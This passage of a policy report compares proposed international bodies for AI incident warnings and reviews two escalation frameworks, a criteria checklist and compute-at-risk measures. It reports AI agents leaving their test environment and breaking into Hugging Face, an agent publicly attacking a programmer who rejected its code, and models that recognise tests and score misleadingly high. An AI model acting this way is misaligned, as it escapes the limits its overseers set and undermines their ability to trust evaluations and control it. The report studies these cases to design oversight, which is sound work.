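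Wong acknowledged that the exchange would have to respect security and commercial sensitivities, but neither CNA nor The Straits Times describes any protection for those who report, of the kind American pilots have. Neither mentions a host, budget or start date.

A developer could improve the pilot without waiting for a law. At the Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats. If OpenAI joined the pilot and promised to tell any participant who asked whether an agent was one of its own, it would provide the one piece of information that users cannot supply.

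### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring in the states that stayed outside. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction.

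The G20's great advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it. But it has no permanent staff to receive reports or inspect anything, and because it works by consensus, either country could insist on wording so general that disclosing incidents would mean little. Britain would also be asking others for something its own law does not require. That may still be true when the negotiations start, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Business Quarter* (December 2026).

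### An agency like the one for nuclear power

Støre compared the institution proposed in the Call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is much stronger than anything the Call's signatories have so far set up. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can refer violations to the Security Council. A convention agreed in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, also requires states to promptly notify countries that a nuclear accident may affect. A similar duty for AI would have required the US government to notify Germany and Australia once it knew that an American company's agents had entered systems there.

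Inspection would be harder to copy. The treaty behind it requires most states to accept IAEA inspectors, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, admit them voluntarily. AI inspectors would be needed most in those two countries. Both also have vetoes in the Security Council, so neither would have much to fear from a referral there.

AI models are also harder to inspect than uranium, a physical material that inspectors can weigh, because a developer can copy a model in secret. Inspectors could monitor training chips instead, but they could miss dangerous models that need relatively few chips.

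Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a smaller start at the Security Council. States could agree on narrow bans they all support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying agreements. Without these systems, a new agency's inspectors would have no reliable way to do their work.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it could do with an early signal | What it lacks |
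|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 scientists | Assess published evidence and explain it to every government | Access to company records |
| Institution proposed in the Call | UN members, if they agree | Bring states together before harm occurs | Thresholds, and a right to know when a model crosses one |
| Singapore's pilot | Volunteers | Connect reports from several countries | A developer's duty to answer |
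| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Commit states to disclose incidents | Agreed terms and a body to receive reports |
| Nuclear-style agency | States that accept inspection | Check a government's account on the spot | American consent and a proven method |

### Broad representation or a small group

Supporters of a UN body can point out that AI incidents may harm people anywhere, so everyone should have some say in how the world handles them. The Call's first 20 countries have roughly 490 million people, about 6 per cent of the world's population. The panel has members from all five UN regions, and 117 states voted to appoint them. This gives the panel a recognised right to advise but not to decide, because its members represent only themselves and many of the governments that voted for them are not elected.

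A small group can act without waiting for the United States or China. Fifteen countries could agree on incident categories next month, while a UN treaty might take years and end up weaker. But other countries might later have to adopt the group's definitions, and the countries with the fewest officials to spare for a pilot would have the least influence over them.

The UN panel published a full assessment in 62 days, which shows that a UN body can work quickly. The Call's supporters took 37 days to hold a meeting, which produced a proposal for a pilot. The panel was quick because no government had to approve its text, so the need for states to agree may cause more delay than the number of states involved. A UN body could also send out warnings quickly if its members let its staff do so without a vote.

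Neither side has much access to the evidence. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they can decline. Among the Call's original supporters, the European Commission has the clearest legal power to question frontier developers about incidents. It attended the October meeting and could ask OpenAI or Anthropic the pilot's questions, though confidentiality rules would probably limit what it could share.

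The two approaches could also be combined. Wong suggested drawing on the panel's work, and the pilot could give the panel reports that no developer had selected. The panel could then look for patterns across countries instead of relying on what OpenAI chose to publish. But some of those reports would describe failures at companies that compete with members' employers. Members' industry ties are a modest problem while the panel reads only public documents, but they would become a serious one if it began to receive confidential warnings.

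## Two written designs for passing warnings upward, and how they were tested

Countries that joined Singapore's pilot would have to decide which reports to share with other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) offer eight criteria for this decision and try them out on ten past incidents. Mehta proposes a system that would start earlier, inside the companies, by tightening safeguards as risk builds up across the industry, but nobody has tested it.

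### Two proposals from 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts developers' information by who should receive it. Governments would receive the most, including plans for coming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information only about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, which keeps commercial plans away from rivals. A developer would receive such information only if it also contributed some. This rule rewards openness, but it would also deny information to a company that was reluctant to share, even if its customers might be in danger. The government body receiving the reports would need secure systems, technical skill, the power to act, and independence. Gomez and colleagues address the later question of when one government should involve others.

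Mehta's division of work into finders, a coordinator and defenders comes from *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. That proposal drew on interviews with 66 experts and on how security researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. In one of its scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, and officials use the model to find and repair weak points. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

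The scenario depends on the company reporting the danger. The same proposal lists reasons why it might not, such as fear that officials would leak trade secrets. A tester who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might also be breaking the law. In 2024 an executive order required companies to report some test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Eight criteria in order

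Gomez and colleagues drew their criteria from California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and incident rules in other industries. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes: *escalate* (call for an international response), *alert* (send other countries information or offer help), or *discard* (take no international action, though a national authority may still act).

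1. **Cause.** Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor also records a high, medium or low level of confidence. If AI played no part, the incident is out.
2. **Scope.** Does the incident fall in an excluded field? Some laws leave out military systems, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system? A yes to any of these means escalating at once, before any harm.
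4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? If so, the assessor judges them together. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Harm.** Has harm occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of one to five? Level 4 or 5 in any one category means escalating.
6. **Spread.** Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries? If so, the assessor escalates. Harm still spreading across borders also means escalating if containing it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise an alert.
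7. **Permanence.** Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. **Near misses.** Did someone narrowly avert an incident that would have reached Level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If so, the assessor sends an alert.

The researchers began with 27 possible criteria. They rejected the attacker's intent as a criterion because assessors rarely know it in the first hours, and the international health rules apply whether or not an outbreak was deliberate.

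To judge permanence, assessors consider whether anyone can stop the harm, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the damage to society. At each of these four stages they estimate D, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If control is permanently lost, D is 1 for every later stage. The first decision uses the highest value of D consistent with the evidence, because a government that dismisses an incident too early may lose its chance to respond.

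### The ten incidents

The researchers walked each criterion through ten publicly reported incidents, then changed details to see whether the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Escalate | Harm (5) |
| Sexualised images of real people, including children, made with Grok | Escalate | Spread (6) |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near misses (8) |
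| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Spread (6) |
| AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near misses (8) |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Cause (1) |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope (2) |
| OpenAI's British Columbia account | Discard | Cause (1) |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Harm, judged as a group (4 and 5) |
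| Russian-linked false articles meant to enter AI training data | Escalate | Harm, judged as a group (4 and 5) |

The Moltbook case is the most encouraging for early warning. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to spend money. The platform fixed the flaw within hours, so little harm followed. The framework still produced an alert, because a thief could have done severe damage and other platforms might have the same weakness.

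Several other results do not follow from the framework's own rules. The researchers estimated the harm from the targeting systems at Level 5 but discarded them because they were military, although Criterion 2 does not exclude any field. They suggest that such cases might need referral to another body. They also discarded the ricin case because nobody knew whether the accused had used AI, but under Criterion 1 a case should stay open while the evidence is unclear. If a chatbot had been confirmed to have helped with making ricin, the case would have been escalated immediately.

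The paper also scores the chatbot case inconsistently. Its table of results puts the combined harm at Level 4, which should have settled the matter at criterion 5, while the main text puts it below Level 4. The outcome is the same either way, but if the designers could not agree on a score with months to think, officials with a few hours would probably disagree more often.

The British Columbia result matters most for misuse signals. The researchers discarded the case because they had no evidence that ChatGPT had helped to cause the shooting, though it was a place where someone could have noticed the danger. That limit is sensible for a framework about AI incidents, but it means that a developer holding a customer's violent messages would need a different channel, such as a duty to tell the police.

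The framework's own designers ran this test, on cases whose outcomes they already knew. It shows where the wording fails, but not how many false alarms the framework would produce or whether separate assessors would agree. Gomez and colleagues want policymakers, developers and members of the public to try the framework in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an incident as if it were happening.

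### Four faults in current laws

The exercise was more revealing about existing law. Gomez and colleagues identify four faults that could cause authorities to miss serious incidents.

Most legal duties to report begin only once harm is confirmed. A developer whose model weights have been stolen can detect the theft but cannot see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable when it results in death or injury, which the developer may never learn about. The researchers would escalate before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They use the British Columbia shooting to illustrate the problem with waiting for confirmed harm, but the shooting would not have met the triggers they propose.

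Laws also tend to treat incidents separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate Level 2 or 3, but all of them together could reach Level 4 or 5. EU rules require banks to combine related computer failures from a six-month period and assess the total, but no similar rule requires AI developers to report patterns.

Some thresholds are nearly impossible to measure quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident can be serious if it infringes obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply that test, a developer would need to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. Regulators could choose measurable proxies in advance, but proxies that are easy to count may leave out some of the rights the law protects.

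The fourth fault is treating a continuing harm as a single event. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, while milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Such harm has no starting date, and it always crosses borders when a model is used worldwide, so Criterion 6 would require escalation every day. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. But OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so regulators would first need common categories and continuous figures. They would also have to decide openly how much psychological harm is normal, which each company now decides for itself.

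### Applying the criteria to Hugging Face

The paper came out in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The answers below are therefore this report's, not findings by Gomez and colleagues. They apply the paper's criteria to the facts at two moments: when staff first saw the message board, and when OpenAI learned of its part in the intrusion.

| Criterion | Message board, about 26 May | Intrusion, 20 July |
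|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | In scope | In scope |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Probably not, since staff could stop the tests | Arguably loss of control |
| 4. Pattern | None that staff had recognised | Yes, the network alert was 14 days before the break-in |
| 5. Harm | None known | Yes, but probably below Level 4 |
| 6. Spread | No known harm abroad | Depends on which incidents belong to the group |
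| 7. Permanence | No | Probably not |
| 8. Near misses | No, on a strict reading | Yes |
| **Outcome** | **Discard** | **Alert or escalate** |

The July result depends on what counts as a developer confirming that it can stop its system. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, which suggests it had not lost control. But for three days it did not know they were inside another company, so it could hardly have confirmed that it could stop them. Gomez and colleagues found no loss of control in the case of the agent that attacked a programmer, because that agent had stayed within its permitted environment. OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so escalation seems the better reading.

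If an assessor disagreed, criterion 6 might still lead to escalation. Grouping the intrusion with the takeover of the German website would mean that harm occurred in more than one country, though OpenAI says the two were unrelated. On its own, the intrusion would at least produce an alert under criterion 8, because it could have been much worse and similar failures had happened at Anthropic and Meta.

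Even escalation would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and other governments would have heard at most a day before the public did.

The May result is more worrying because the framework would have discarded a sign that came 46 days before the intrusion. Criterion 8 covers narrowly averted disasters, and the message board had not yet come close to causing one. Gomez and colleagues were less strict with the agent that attacked a programmer, sending an alert because similar behaviour could become severe if it spread. The same reasoning would have justified an alert in May. They left most hazards out of criterion 8 because assessors would have to estimate the probability of harm that has not happened. That estimate is unavoidable for early signals, so the criterion should cover hazards explicitly, perhaps with a lower-grade alert that does not require anyone to act.

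### Who would apply the framework, and who would object

Developers would notice most of the warning signs. A single company can recognise a technical fault that recurs in its own systems, but only someone with reports from several companies can see the same behaviour in different models. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers start by pooling counts and trends, without confidential details, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Pooled figures would still have missed most of the Russian campaign. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some groups of incidents that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

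National bodies would provide the legal authority and report on their own ability to respond. Under the health rules, 196 countries report each year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. With similar reports on AI, assessors would know in advance which countries were likely to need help.

At the global level, the framework provides a common test but does not set up an institution. Gomez and colleagues do not say who would receive an escalated warning, or who would decide when two governments reached different answers.

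Developers would probably object to handing over conversation logs and internal safety records, and the researchers doubt they would do so unless the law required it. The Forum would also prefer to keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. The United States could accept the criteria as a checklist but reject any foreign body's right to apply them to an American company. People whose injuries are hard to count could object to the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues admit that it gives more weight to deaths and financial losses than to psychological harm, and that it makes no adjustment when the victims are children.

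### A warning system borrowed from banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked banks one by one and paid less attention to risks that many banks were taking at once. The later Basel III rules added safeguards for the whole system, such as requiring banks to build up extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes an equivalent for AI models that companies use internally, for research, testing and production. The proposal would cover OpenAI's hacking tests, but not the customers behind the espionage campaign or the British Columbia account.

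Finders would report to a national coordinator any dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches or hidden flaws in a model's training. Four separate groups of defenders would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft and sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, such as cutting a model's network access. The defenders would be independent of the company that reported, although company engineers could take turns serving and step aside when their own employer was involved.

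The coordinator would also look for links between companies' problems. If the same type of jailbreak worked on two companies' systems within one reporting period, the coordinator could warn the other companies before they discovered it. It would also watch for shared weak points, such as a common cloud provider or testing tool.

### Three measures of risk

Mehta's main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

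effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous system for A and its most widely deployed system for R.

Mehta works through an invented "Model X", a research agent that about 400 employees use. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Mehta gives it an autonomy of 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write code that other systems later use. The best estimate is:

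3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The coordinator would use the top of each range instead:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so the model falls into it only if the cautious figure is used. A company that reveals less gets wider ranges and stricter controls, so companies have a reason to be open. The company's partial disclosure of the agent's tools, which Mehta blames for the result, explains only part of it. Proving that autonomy was exactly 0.70 would still have left the cautious figure at 5.25 × 10^25, while proving that reach was 0.15 would have lowered it to about 3.8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

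Multiplying by reach creates another problem, because a powerful model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach and so scores close to zero. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever reach changes. The second rule would have required a new score for OpenAI's agents in May, when staff saw them using the internet. But staff would have had to tell the coordinator, and the news did not even reach the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents.

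Another measure, cumulative red-team hours, gives more weight to hours from testers with greater independence and better access. Model X's 1,680 hours of testing count as 588, mainly because the company's own team, which has an independence weight of 0.3, did 1,200 of them. The alignment robustness score rates, from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. A model that recognises when it is being tested could score misleadingly high, a problem Mehta acknowledges in evaluations generally.

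| Measure | Model X | Illustrative threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more | Strictest tier |
| Cumulative red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too unstable |

The company would have to isolate the agent from most of the network and stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit. The company also could not give the agent more users or tools until outsiders had tested it further.

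### The index of rapid progress

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to detect a build-up across the industry. It tracks how fast the combined compute-at-risk of the most important developers is rising over weeks to a few quarters, whether models are crossing dangerous-ability thresholds, and how quickly scores on agent tests are improving. When the index rose, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten every company's safeguards, and explain its decision. It could relax them when progress slowed, which might make the system easier for companies to accept.

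Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish racing from general progress or the spread of new ideas. A stronger sign of racing would be a rising index and falling red-team hours at several companies, though someone would still have to find out why the hours fell.

The main part of the index also misses increases across the whole industry, because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. If every company doubled its models' autonomy, every score would stay the same. If only the leader doubled its own, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its best estimate would halve, though the model had not changed. A fixed scale would be better for detecting a race, although Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. The tests of dangerous abilities and agent skills would partly make up for this weakness, so they may deserve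 more weight than compute-at-risk.

### What remains untested, and who would object

Mehta's paper contains no experiments. In its example, the weights for testers' access are placeholders, all the thresholds and tiers are illustrative, and the independence weights and robustness score are invented. The arithmetic shows how the parts would fit together, but it is not evidence that a model scoring 6.4 × 10^25 is more dangerous than one scoring half as much.

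Mehta proposes exercises in which one team simulates a threat, such as an insider stealing an agent or a sudden surge at several companies, and another team responds. Observers would time how long the coordinator takes to sort the reports and how long the defenders take to act. Such exercises could test the reporting chain fairly soon, but testing the measures would take longer because it requires comparing scores with what later went wrong, and there are few serious incidents. Banking regulators had decades of reports before they could measure the links between banks.

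Companies could also manipulate the scores by choosing convenient values for autonomy and reach. Banks did something similar with their own risk estimates, and regulators responded by requiring the total to be at least 72.5 per cent of a standard calculation. Mehta would have companies publish both their own score and a standard one, and let auditors check the difference.

Under the design, developers would supply the evidence and accept the controls, and national coordinators would hold most of the power. At the global level there would be a common reporting format and mutual recognition, but no world regulator. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would discourage companies from moving to avoid the rules. Countries outside that group could fairly complain that others had set the thresholds for risks that affect them too.

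Developers would dispute freezing a valuable research agent on the basis of rough estimates. Smaller ones might fear the cost of compliance, although Mehta would put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Mehta acknowledges that the proposed American hosts, CAISI and the export control agency, might also be reluctant to enforce the rules.

Officials might also abuse the system by using safety reports to spy on companies, demand secret access to models or punish a developer that had fallen out of favour. Mehta would limit what the reports contain, make it an offence to use them for other purposes, and let companies challenge decisions in court. The law would also expire unless legislators renewed it, so a government that had misused the reports would need a new vote to keep collecting them.
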